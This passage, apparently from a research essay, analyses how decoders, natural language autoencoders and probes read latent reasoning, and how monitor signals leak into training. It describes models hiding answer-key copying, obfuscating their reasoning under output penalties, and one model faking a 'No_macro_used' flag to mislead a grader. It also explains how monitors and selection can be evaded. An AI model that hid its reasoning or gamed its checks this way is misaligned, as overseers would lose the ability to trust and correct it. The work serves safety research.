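| Answer only, no reasoning steps | 18.7% |
| Gradual replacement of written steps | 31.2% |
| The same, with states pulled towards embeddings | 23.2% |
| The same, with a jointly trained decoder, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| The same, with a jointly trained decoder, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

The decoder did not help without the gradual replacement. A model with only latent states and a joint decoder reached 18.2 per cent, about the same as a model with no reasoning.

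Chen and colleagues then froze the best version of each model and trained a new decoder to recover the written steps from the model's states. The models whose steps the decoder recovered best were also the most accurate. The researchers conclude that decodability is a prerequisite for performance and suggest that training for it discourages opaque or deceptive reasoning. The first claim has some support, at least for GPT-2 on arithmetic. The second doesn't follow, because their measure tests only whether the reference step can be recovered from the state, and the same state can also contain a number from the answer key.

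### What benign reference steps teach

All of these models learned from correct solutions to ordinary problems, so their reasoning contained nothing to hide. The same loss could have a different effect on a reasoner that sometimes copies from an answer key. The reference steps for the pencil problem are still "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 9 = 39", because whoever prepared the data wrote out an honest solution. If the model copies 39 from the key, the answer loss is low because 39 is right, but the step loss is low only if the two states decode as a multiplication and a subtraction.

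Suppose the decoder gives the honest text a probability of 0.6 and "copy 39 from the key" a probability of 0.4. Training changes the reasoner to raise the 0.6, which lowers the 0.4. A monitor that penalised the "copy 39" readout would push the reasoner in the same direction. If all the reference steps are benign, the explanation loss therefore trains latent states to decode as benign whatever the model is doing, even with β at zero and no monitor in the system.

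The loss might also help. The decoder receives only the state, so z_1 must contain the 48, or something close to it, before the decoder can reliably write it. The model presumably has to do the multiplication to put it there, and then it gains less from copying. But the model still doesn't have to use the 48 to produce its answer.

Some evidence suggests that latent reasoners can carry meaningful states without depending on them much. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on the states of Coconut-style models. Removing every latent state changed the answer in only 10.7 per cent of cases. Substituting the states from a different problem changed it in 2.5 per cent, whereas substituting another problem's written reasoning changed it in 95 per cent. They emphasise other results, such as small edits to early states that changed up to 24 per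 cent of answers, and they regard the states as faithful encodings of the reasoning. The figures seem to fit the weaker conclusion that the states can influence the answer but the model often reaches it without them. These models had no decoder loss, so SIM-CoT models, which do have one, may depend more on their states.

A developer who knew which answers the model copied could correct the references, so that whenever the model copies, the reference step reads "copy 39 from the key". The loss would then train the state to reveal the copying. But the developer wanted the decoder to provide that information in the first place.

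Image classifiers provide an older example of how joint training can undermine a readable layer. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one network scores human-readable concepts in a photograph, such as whether a bird has yellow wings, and a second network predicts the species from those scores alone. In joint training, errors about the species change the concept network too, so it can learn to reduce them by encoding extra information about the species in its scores, which researchers call leakage. A reader takes scores of 0.83 and 0.86 for "yellow wings" to mean the same thing, but the second network can learn to treat them differently.

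Sequential training freezes the concept network before training the second one, so nothing rewards the concept network for leaking. The scores can still contain extra information by accident, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the second network can exploit it. Independent training prevents this by training the second network on the true yes-or-no labels instead of the scores, so it never learns to use the extra information. A latent reasoner with a joint decoder has less protection against leakage than any of these classifiers, because its answer doesn't have to pass through the readable layer.

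### Stopping the gradient

A stopped gradient removes the decoder's influence on the reasoner while letting the decoder keep up as the reasoner changes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, use one in a system whose latents are discrete symbols instead of continuous vectors. They render written reasoning as images, compress the images into a vocabulary of latent tokens, and train a language model to reason in those tokens. A separate decoder learns to turn the tokens back into the written reasoning y, with the loss

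L_dec = −Σ_t log p_φ(y_t | y_(<t), sg[G(z)])

where G(z) stands for the language model's embeddings of the latent tokens. The stop-gradient is there so that the decoder can translate the latents without disturbing the language model's representations.

But the reference solutions still shape the reasoner, because the language model learns by imitating latent tokens made from them. It therefore learns to produce latents with benign meanings, even though the decoder's loss is never used to train it. Coconut's gradual replacement and CODI's imitation of a teacher raise a milder version of the same concern, since both methods train on reference reasoning but don't train the states for any particular decoder.

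A final stage of reinforcement learning then uses the readouts to reward the reasoner. The decoder translates each attempt into text, and a frozen evaluator model tries to solve the problem using that text. The reasoner earns extra reward if the evaluator gets the right answer, so an attempt at the pencil problem scores higher when its readout leads the evaluator to 39. This rewards convincing working, whether or not the reasoner got its own answer that way. It is training pressure by the definition used here, but a developer who looked only at the decoder's loss would conclude that the decoder was isolated.

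With a true stop-gradient, the reasoner ends up exactly as it would have without a decoder, so the tables above give an estimate of the accuracy lost by training the two separately. Wei and colleagues' models would lose between 0.6 and 9 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues' between 3.7 and 7.9. These are small models doing arithmetic, and the losses could shrink or grow with scale.

Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable without readable text. Resetting the optimiser each time a new latent step was introduced raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' gradual-replacement model from 24.7 to 31.2 per cent. CoLT's loss for predicting the next state gave a smaller gain when used alone, from 63.6 to 65.8.

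### Fitting a decoder to a frozen reasoner

When the decoder comes last, the choice of training signal matters even more, because the reasoner has had no reason to make its states readable. The simplest decoder is a linear map. Chang, Bai and colleagues ran each problem through a model that writes out its reasoning and recorded the hidden state c_t at the end of each written step. They averaged the latent states that roughly corresponded to that step, giving z̄_t, and fitted a map f_φ by minimising

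L_map = E[1 − cos(f_φ(z̄_t), c_t)]

Training changes only φ. Mapping the latent states raised their cosine similarity to the written states by 0.61. The map outputs a vector, which someone still has to match to a known step or project onto the vocabulary. Even without the map, the logit lens's top token was correct 38 per cent of the time.

This map can't put pressure on the reasoner, but its reference steps are just as benign as SIM-CoT's. It has only learned to produce states that belong to honest working, so it may turn a state that amounts to copying into the nearest honest step. The same applies to any text decoder that learns only from reference solutions, even if the developer freezes the reasoner. Training the decoder separately avoids the risk that joint training will make the states themselves look benign, but a decoder trained on benign references can still make the readouts look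 benign.

A natural language autoencoder needs no reference text for its main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs for ordinary Claude models, which reason in writing. The describer and the rebuilder both start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives an activation h from a middle-to-late layer, inserted into its prompt in place of a token, and writes a description d, from which the rebuilder has to reproduce h. With φ for the describer's weights and ψ for the rebuilder's, the loss is

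L(φ, ψ) = E‖h − R_ψ(d)‖², where the describer samples d given h

The model under study only supplies activations, so its weights don't change. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and true activations as targets. The describer is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

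1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70 per cent of the variance. Always guessing the mean would score zero.

Starting directly from copies of the model didn't work, because the describer had never been given an activation in place of a token and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. They trained the describer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the rebuilder to reconstruct that activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and the main training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

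### Whether an NLA's descriptions are true

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The describer could write gibberish if the rebuilder could decode it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start and a penalty on drifting away from ordinary language are enough to keep the text readable in practice. Making it true is harder, and their NLAs often get the theme of a passage right but the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king it never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

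The researchers also have evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to point to "mouse", used the rebuilder to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model dropped "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. NLAs have also helped people find and debug problems in training.

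The implausible NLA mentioned in the previous section came from a test of how much depends on the warm start. Researchers trained NLAs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using text supplied by Claude. They asked Claude for its best guesses about what the model was representing for one NLA, and for related statements that were all false for another. A second Claude model then judged whether the NLAs' statements were true of the passage.

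| Warm start | Variance explained, after warm start and at the end | Plausible statements, after warm start and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second NLA almost caught up in reconstruction while 99.3 per cent of its statements remained implausible. The first became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. One explanation is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up, and an NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the passage still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false statements may also have followed a pattern that the rebuilder could learn, so a wrong statement about the passage still identified the right activation.

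The training did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers ended every description with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. Praise for Carthage mixed into the descriptions had almost vanished by step 200. So reconstruction pressure seems to filter out irrelevant statements much better than false but informative ones.

The study used one small model and a fifth of the training text that Anthropic used for the same model, so a well-resourced NLA may do better. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, even though it explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either Qwen NLA. Of its claims about theme, 64 per cent were judged plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about named things and 24 per cent of those about details were.

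The warm start raises another problem for a latent reasoner. Claude can summarise the text that led to an ordinary activation, but z_2 in the pencil problem follows a state that nobody can read. A developer would probably use the honest working, "48 − 9 = 39", as the starting description. If NLAs tend to keep making the kinds of statements they started with, as the experiment suggests, the warm start would reintroduce benign references. Including descriptions of copying and other misbehaviour in the initial data might help, though this seems to be untested.

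A subtler risk is that the describer and rebuilder, which train together, could develop a private code. Something similar happened with CycleGAN, an image system in which one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair when the recovered photograph matched the original. In 2017, Chu and colleagues found that the recovered photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps, such as marks on roofs. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that the second network could read but people could barely see.

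An NLA has the same basic structure, with text in place of the map. Its text carries far fewer bits than an image and has to stay close to ordinary language, so it has less room for hidden signals. Word choice and punctuation could still carry some. A frozen reasoner plays no part in this signaling, but a good reconstruction score could come partly from information that a human reader of the description doesn't get. A developer can test for this by having another model paraphrase the descriptions and measuring how much the variance explained falls. A large fall would suggest that the exact wording matters more than the meaning.

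### Which version of the reasoner to fit

A decoder fitted to an earlier checkpoint gradually goes out of date as the reasoner trains further. Refitting the decoder to the latest checkpoint may solve this, but it can fail if the reasoner has learned to conceal something by then.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) demonstrated this on ordinary activations in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as which word the model has in mind. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, and strict copies refused to reveal it. Some copies trained only on the game, and others on an even mixture of the game and ordinary conversation.

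They then trained one oracle for each copy and one for the original Qwen model, using the same questions and procedure and changing only the source of the activations. For cooperative copies trained only on the game, the oracles recovered the secret word at these rates.

| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or close meaning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
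| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the most relevant activations was the worst at finding the word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy could still find "moon", so the training had not simply made it worse at reading activations in general. When a single model hid both words, the "leaf" oracle found only "moon" and the "moon" oracle found only "leaf".

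A simple probe on the oracle's hidden states could still identify the word far more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The oracle had therefore encoded the word but failed to report it, often giving another answer with high confidence. When the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from one group of layers at a time, removing it from layers 18 to 23 did most to restore the probability of the right word.

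Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact computation responsible. Possibly, traces of the secret word were present throughout the oracle's training activations but didn't help it answer the training questions, so it learned to disregard them. The study covers one model family and five artificial secrets. Strict copies were harder for all the oracles to read, and the oracles differed less on them.

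Whether NLAs develop the same blind spot is unknown, but the formula for variance explained gives some reason to worry. If a concealed concept adds the same vector to every activation, that vector becomes part of the average h̄. The rebuilder can learn to add it every time, so the describer can't increase the variance explained by mentioning it. This effect is less likely to hide a concept that is active only on some inputs, since the rebuilder needs the description to determine when to include it.

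The results also suggest that an older decoder can remain useful. The oracle trained on the original model had never encountered activations from a concealing copy, yet it read the cooperative ones best. The fine-tuning was fairly light, though, and a long run of reinforcement learning could move a reasoner much further from its starting point. A developer can keep the decoder from before a training run, fit a new one afterwards, and investigate where their readouts disagree. If the answer key appears only in the old decoder's readout, that decoder may be out of date, or the new one may have learned not to report the key. A separate test of the model's behaviour, such as planting a wrong number in the key, can help distinguish these two explanations.

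The main choices compare as follows.

| Choice | What the explanation loss changes | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on reference steps | Reasoner and decoder | Benign references train the states to decode as benign | Readouts show honest working on problems where a planted key proves that the model copied |
| Stopped gradient | Decoder only | The reasoner loses the accuracy gain from joint training, 0.6 to 9 points in small models | The decoder's loss has a non-zero gradient at the reasoner, or readouts feed into a reward |
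| Decoder fitted afterwards to reference steps | Decoder only | The decoder may be unable to describe misbehaviour | Readouts stay the same when an intervention changes how the model gets its answer |
| NLA fitted afterwards | Describer and rebuilder | Extra training, and many false details | Variance explained is high but statements about known inputs are false, or paraphrasing lowers it sharply |
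| Decoder from an earlier checkpoint | Nothing in the current reasoner | Accuracy declines as the reasoner changes | Reconstruction gets worse on the newer version |
| Decoder refitted to the current checkpoint | Decoder only | Repeated training, and a possible blind spot for concealed concepts | An older decoder or a probe finds a concept that the new decoder leaves out |

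## Keeping monitors out of the training loop

Freezing the reasoner while the decoder trains prevents the explanation loss from changing the reasoner's weights. But a monitor's judgement of the decoder's readouts can still change them through a gradient, a reward, a filter on training examples, a choice between checkpoints, or a developer who keeps adjusting the data and settings until the alarms stop. These routes are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, though a weak one can add up with repeated use.

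### How a judgement reaches the weights

A gradient gives training the most detailed information about a monitor. When a probe scores a latent state of 2,048 numbers and the score is part of the loss, every training step computes how to change each of those numbers to lower the score. A developer can prevent this by running the probe in a separate process on saved copies of the states. At 16 bits per number, one state takes 4,096 bytes, so saving six states for each of a million problems needs about 25 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Delay is a bigger drawback, since a probe that runs afterwards can't interrupt the reasoning it scores.

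Probes can also run live and stay out of training, provided their scores go only to the people and systems that respond to incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every sampled token. If an alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

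A reward gives only one number for a whole attempt, so training has to find by trial and error which changes raise it. Keeping monitors out of the training loop means keeping readouts and probe scores away from everything that determines the reward, including what human raters see. The drawback is that a grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model calculated 39 or copied it from the answer key, so both are rewarded.

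Even with that barrier in place, an alarm can become part of the reward by accident. If a live monitor stops suspicious attempts and the training code gives every unfinished attempt a reward of zero, the code penalises suspicious readouts. In the invented example below, a batch of 100 attempts contains 10 hacks that the monitor flags and 10 that it misses, each worth a reward of 1, and 80 honest attempts worth 0.3 on average. Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract the batch average from each reward and then make attempts with a positive result more likely. The table gives that result for each kind of hack.

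| Treatment of flagged attempts | Flagged hacks | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scored like the others | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Removed from the batch | 0 | +0.62 |
| Stopped and given zero | −0.34 | +0.66 |
| Task repaired so that no hack earns anything | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Filtering out flagged attempts is gentler than penalizing them because training no longer pushes against the flagged hacks, but the hacks that the monitor misses still become more common relative to them. The same thing happens when a developer generates many solutions, discards those with suspicious readouts and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The developer can instead filter on something other than the readout, such as whether the answer changes when someone plants a wrong number in the key. This takes extra runs and will leave some bad examples in the data.

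A filter or penalty used on one model can also affect later models. Redwood Research points out in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on unmonitorable reasoning. A developer who wants to rule this out has to record which model produced each training example and which monitors had influenced that model.

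Even if a monitor is used only after training, it can influence the final model if developers use it to choose between checkpoints. To prevent this, they can choose a checkpoint using task results and behavioural tests, then run the monitor only on that checkpoint. This rule is hard to keep because, if the checkpoint fails, the developer may have to abandon an expensive run even though another saved checkpoint appears clean.

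Monitors can also enter the training loop through developers' decisions, which is the last route. In 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which the model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all its environments, and the team noticed each one. More recently, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* summarised a post in which OpenAI said it tracks signs of problem behaviour during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, correct or stop. Ignoring such signs would be reckless, but a developer who keeps changing the data mixture and retraining until the same alarm stops is optimising against the monitor by hand. To limit this, the developer can write down in advance what would count as a repair and let a separate team hold the readouts. Debugging then takes longer, because the people who can fix the problem have less information about it.

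### Choosing among checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 2,000 candidate checkpoints from runs with different seeds and settings. Of these, 10 per cent are sound, 5 per cent misbehave but hide it, and 85 per cent misbehave visibly. The monitor rejects 95 per cent of the visible group and none of the others.

| Type of checkpoint | Candidates | Pass the monitor | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
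| Sound | 200 | 200 | 52% |
| Hides its misbehaviour | 100 | 100 | 26% |
| Misbehaves visibly | 1,700 | 85 | 22% |

The share of checkpoints that hide has risen from 5 to 26 per cent because the monitor removed most of the others. The hiding checkpoints were there from the start, and no gradient came from the monitor.

The screening was still worth doing, because it raised the chance that a randomly chosen checkpoint is sound from 10 per cent to 52 per cent among the survivors. But there are two sound checkpoints for every hiding one both before and after screening, so passing the monitor doesn't help distinguish sound checkpoints from hiding ones. Making the monitor better at catching visible misbehaviour wouldn't change that ratio. Even if it rejected all 1,700 visible cases, a third of the survivors would be hiding checkpoints.

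A second monitor that catches some of the hidden cases would help. If it flags 60 per cent of each bad group and 5 per cent of the sound group, it would pass 190 sound checkpoints, 40 hiding ones and 34 visible ones from the 385 survivors, reducing the hiding share to 15 per cent. Those 40 have passed both monitors, so neither provides any further information about them.

The pass rate limits how much damage one round of selection can do. If a fraction p of the candidates pass, no type can increase its share by more than a factor of 1/p. Here p is 385/2,000, or about 19 per cent, so the factor is 5.2. The factors multiply if the developer trains new candidates from the survivors and screens them just as strictly. After three rounds the limit is about 140, enough in principle to take a trait from 1 in 1,000 candidates to 14 per cent of them. Reaching the limit would require every descendant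 to inherit the trait, which real training doesn't guarantee.

Anyone who takes monitoring seriously will have to select models partly on its results. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model needs to pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. A review is useful only if it can hold a model back, so the practical aim is to use each monitor for few decisions about whether a model advances, and to count those decisions.

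### When only the output earns reward

A developer could block all these routes and still change how the reasoning looks, because the weights that produce the answer also produce the reasoning. The effect is called spillover. Consider a model that writes out its reasoning c and then its answer y to the problem x, with a reward R that depends only on the answer. The standard reinforcement-learning gradient is

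∇_θ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ( ∇_θ log π_θ(c | x) + ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x, c) ) ]

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to its own text. The first term makes any reasoning that preceded a well-rewarded answer more likely, even though the grader never had access to it. The second term trains the answer, but it does so by changing weights that the model also uses for reasoning.

The first term can lead a model to hide something. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 if the answer mentions the key. Suppose also that the answer mentions the key in 80 per cent of cases when the model's reasoning does, and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If every answer is correct, the average reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 when the reasoning mentions the key and 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours reasoning that doesn't mention the key, whether or not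 the model used it.

In *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues report this effect in toy environments. When they penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated on a task in a certain way, its written reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. This happened even when the penalised property was relevant to completing the task. In a comment on the note, Rohin Shah cautioned that the cheating was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning, and that, with only one task, the model could learn rules of thumb specific to it. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could drop reasoning it needed for a harder problem.

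Spillover might still matter more in practice than accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the written reasoning. He thinks the main cause, rather than the accidents, is that the models don't distinguish strongly between their thinking and their output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. He also expects such training to affect what a model tends to write down when it has a choice, more than its ability to reason without writing.

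A penalty on the output affects latent reasoning more directly than written reasoning. Sampling stops gradients from flowing from the answer back to written reasoning. But if latent states are ordinary continuous vectors, the gradient of log π_θ(y | x, z_1, …, z_K) flows back from the answer through every state, so the penalty trains the states themselves. Whether it also changes the readouts depends on how closely the features that the decoder describes are tied to what the model is about to output. The earlier secret-word experiments are somewhat reassuring, because decoders could still name the word at some positions after models had learned to keep it out of their output. But those models weren't latent reasoners, so the experiments don't show what happens to evidence in a chain of latent states.

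One idea raised alongside the research note is to give the reasoning and the final output separate vocabularies, which should reduce spillover. Latent states have no vocabulary, so this can't be applied to them, but blocking the output penalty's gradient from reaching the reasoner might work. A developer could have a separate set of weights write the answer, treat the latent states as constants when applying the penalty, and train the reasoner only on the task reward. The penalty would then change how the model phrases its answer without changing the states behind it. This requires extra parameters, and the answers may get worse, because the reasoner would keep preparing answers that the other weights have learned not to give. The task reward could also still change the states in ways that make them harder to read.

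### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists as a set of initial guidelines, addresses the reward route. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them. They also recommend live monitoring that can pause a run, and blocking thresholds for how often models recognise that they are being tested. Both measures are sensible, but they can let a monitor's judgement influence which model the developer ends up with.

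The recommendation followed several accidents with written reasoning. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Redwood's article, the error occurred in graphical computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes but does not consider them a significant safety problem.

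OpenAI found its cases by checking past runs with a system it built to detect such training automatically. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of the grader's exact input would probably have caught the 8 per cent error. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

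| Exposure of written reasoning | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

If 0.01 per cent of episodes are affected, a 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 30,000 samples, too many to read by hand. Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning in recorded attempts, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes. In a latent reasoner, a developer could substitute readouts from other problems in one test and states in another. Because the grader may score the same attempt differently from one run to the next, the test has to compare any change with that normal variation. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8 per cent error should have taken a few person-hours,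 and building a process to catch such errors reliably a couple of person-weeks. Those are guesses from outside the company, but the effort looks small compared with that of a frontier training run.

Showing afterwards that an exposure did no harm is much harder. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. Redwood Research's review describes a scenario that would fit all of these findings, in which the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts and the grader lowers its score only in those. Since 1.5 per cent of attempts were affected, that would be 15 in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high).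 The effect would be too rare to show up in either measurement, but a very large run might still contain enough such attempts to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

Redwood considers this unlikely. OpenAI staff said they did too, but could not share their reasons. OpenAI also ran several experiments in which pressure on the written reasoning was not enough to change the properties it tested. All but one of these experiments put more samples under pressure than any of the affected releases had. But training may change rare admissions of a bad goal faster or slower than it changes those properties. The same problem would arise with readouts, because a developer can measure whether the decoder still mentions common things such as arithmetic errors, but would learn little from that about statements that were rare to begin with.

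### Repairing the data or rewarding the readout

During the development of Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this using natural language autoencoders. In one transcript, the readouts included a suspicion that the user's first language was really Russian. References to Russian appeared in the readouts before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, references to that language appeared in the readouts well before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

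This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples. Opus 4.6 reasons in writing, so the case doesn't involve latent states.

A developer in this position could repair the faulty examples, for instance by translating each response into English, or penalise readouts that mention a user's supposed native language. The penalty might stop the language switching, but it might only change the model's states until the decoder no longer described the suspicion. Repairing the examples removes the model's reason to form the suspicion, and the developer can easily check the result without a decoder by sending English prompts and looking at the language of the replies.

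How the developer finds the faulty examples also matters. Suppose there are 2,000, and the readouts mention the wrong language in 1,700. If the developer searches for mismatched languages and repairs all 2,000, the repair doesn't depend on the readouts. Deleting only the 1,700 with suspicious readouts is filtering, though the developer would probably call it cleaning the data. It leaves 300 examples that still teach the model to switch languages, and their readouts show no sign of the problem.

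Repairing all 2,000 still applies a little pressure, because the developer used the readouts to decide which fault to look for. Faults that the decoder can describe get repaired, so over many rounds of debugging, the remaining problems will increasingly be ones that the decoder misses, as with the checkpoints that passed the monitor. However, individual repairs don't reward the model for a clean readout, and removing a cause should reduce both visible and hidden versions of the behaviour. The pressure grows if the developer keeps making changes until the readouts look clean, because a change that affects only the readouts then counts as a success.

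A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to hidden intent. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the readouts described this as a way to mislead a grader. The model never mentioned this in its output. The equivalent repair would be a grader that searches the script for macros and ignores the variable. Penalising readouts that mention a grader would leave the flawed check in place, and the model would still be rewarded for getting past it.

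### Reserving, logging and retiring monitors

Developers have to act on some alarms, but once a monitor has guided development, it is no longer independent evidence about the result. Machine learning researchers usually handle this problem by keeping a test set that nobody uses for tuning, and developers can likewise reserve some monitors that nobody uses to guide development.

1. Before training starts, divide the monitors into three groups. Working monitors raise daily alarms and may influence repairs. Gate monitors run only at scheduled reviews. Held-out monitors do not run until the final evaluation.

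2. Make the groups differ in method as well as in name. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples probably share their blind spots, so pressure from one can defeat both. A held-out group might contain an NLA with a different warm start, a decoder from an earlier checkpoint and a probe trained on other data. Compare their errors on known cases before relying on them.

3. Store the held-out monitors where training jobs have no permission to call them. Keep their prompts, their labelled examples and the transcripts they flag out of future training data. Knowing about a monitor can be enough to change what a model writes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes produced far fewer reasoning tokens after being told that its reasoning was monitored.

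4. Record every use in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for agent transcripts, and the same storage would suit this log. An entry might read: "Checkpoint 40,000, gate monitor 2, six candidates, two passed, training lead saw the scores, learning rate changed the next day." The pass rate of one third adds a factor of 3 to the limit on selection. The change of learning rate has no such simple number, but a later reader can at least find out that it happened.

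5. Tell the people who control training as little as they need. A pass or fail on a whole checkpoint passes on at most one bit, whereas a list of flagged readouts shows them which words to get rid of. If a fail requires a diagnosis, use the working monitors for it first.

6. Retire a monitor from its group once its result has changed a training decision, its flagged examples have entered the data, or the reasoner has changed so much that the monitor no longer works on known cases. After the first two, it can still serve as a working monitor. After the third, it needs refitting, and the refitted version needs the same checks as a new one.

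If a held-out monitor raises an alarm at the final evaluation, the developer has to respond, and that monitor no longer counts as held out for any model that comes out of the response. Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't restore its independence if the developer uses the monitor's findings to decide what to change. A developer who expects to need several attempts should therefore prepare several held-out monitors and use them one at a time. If the last one has raised an alarm and there is no replacement, the developer shouldn't release the next model based on clean readouts from monitors that helped shape it.

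## Whether a readout should ever be used as a training signal

A readout may contain the information that a grader who sees only the answer lacks, and keeping monitors out of training means giving up that information. Some researchers therefore want to know whether training could use it.

### The prohibition

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued against using a readout as a training signal, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly. In the edited version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He gives no proportions, but in the earlier two-number example they depended on the penalty for using the hidden route.

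Discussing Baker and colleagues' experiment in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (2025) turned the argument into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. In the pencil problem, the output is the answer, the method is the chain of latent states, and the technique is the decoder with its monitor. He counts any use of the monitor's findings that affects this model or another as pressure, even if a stopped gradient keeps the score out of the loss. Read literally, that includes fixing a faulty task after a monitor exposes it, and he admits that avoiding all such pressure is very hard.

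The rule against training on a readout rests on the claims that the model will learn to hide its intent and that the developer will lose an independent test, which can happen even if the model has become honest.

The empirical evidence for hiding comes from written reasoning, and it depends on how much training the developer does. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Baker and colleagues report that with relatively little reinforcement learning, adding the monitor's score to the reward produced a more capable model that hacked no more than the baseline. Obfuscation appeared later in training. Mowshowitz's explanation is that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than not hacking, so training finds the honest solution first. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that penalising "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most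 misbehaviour.

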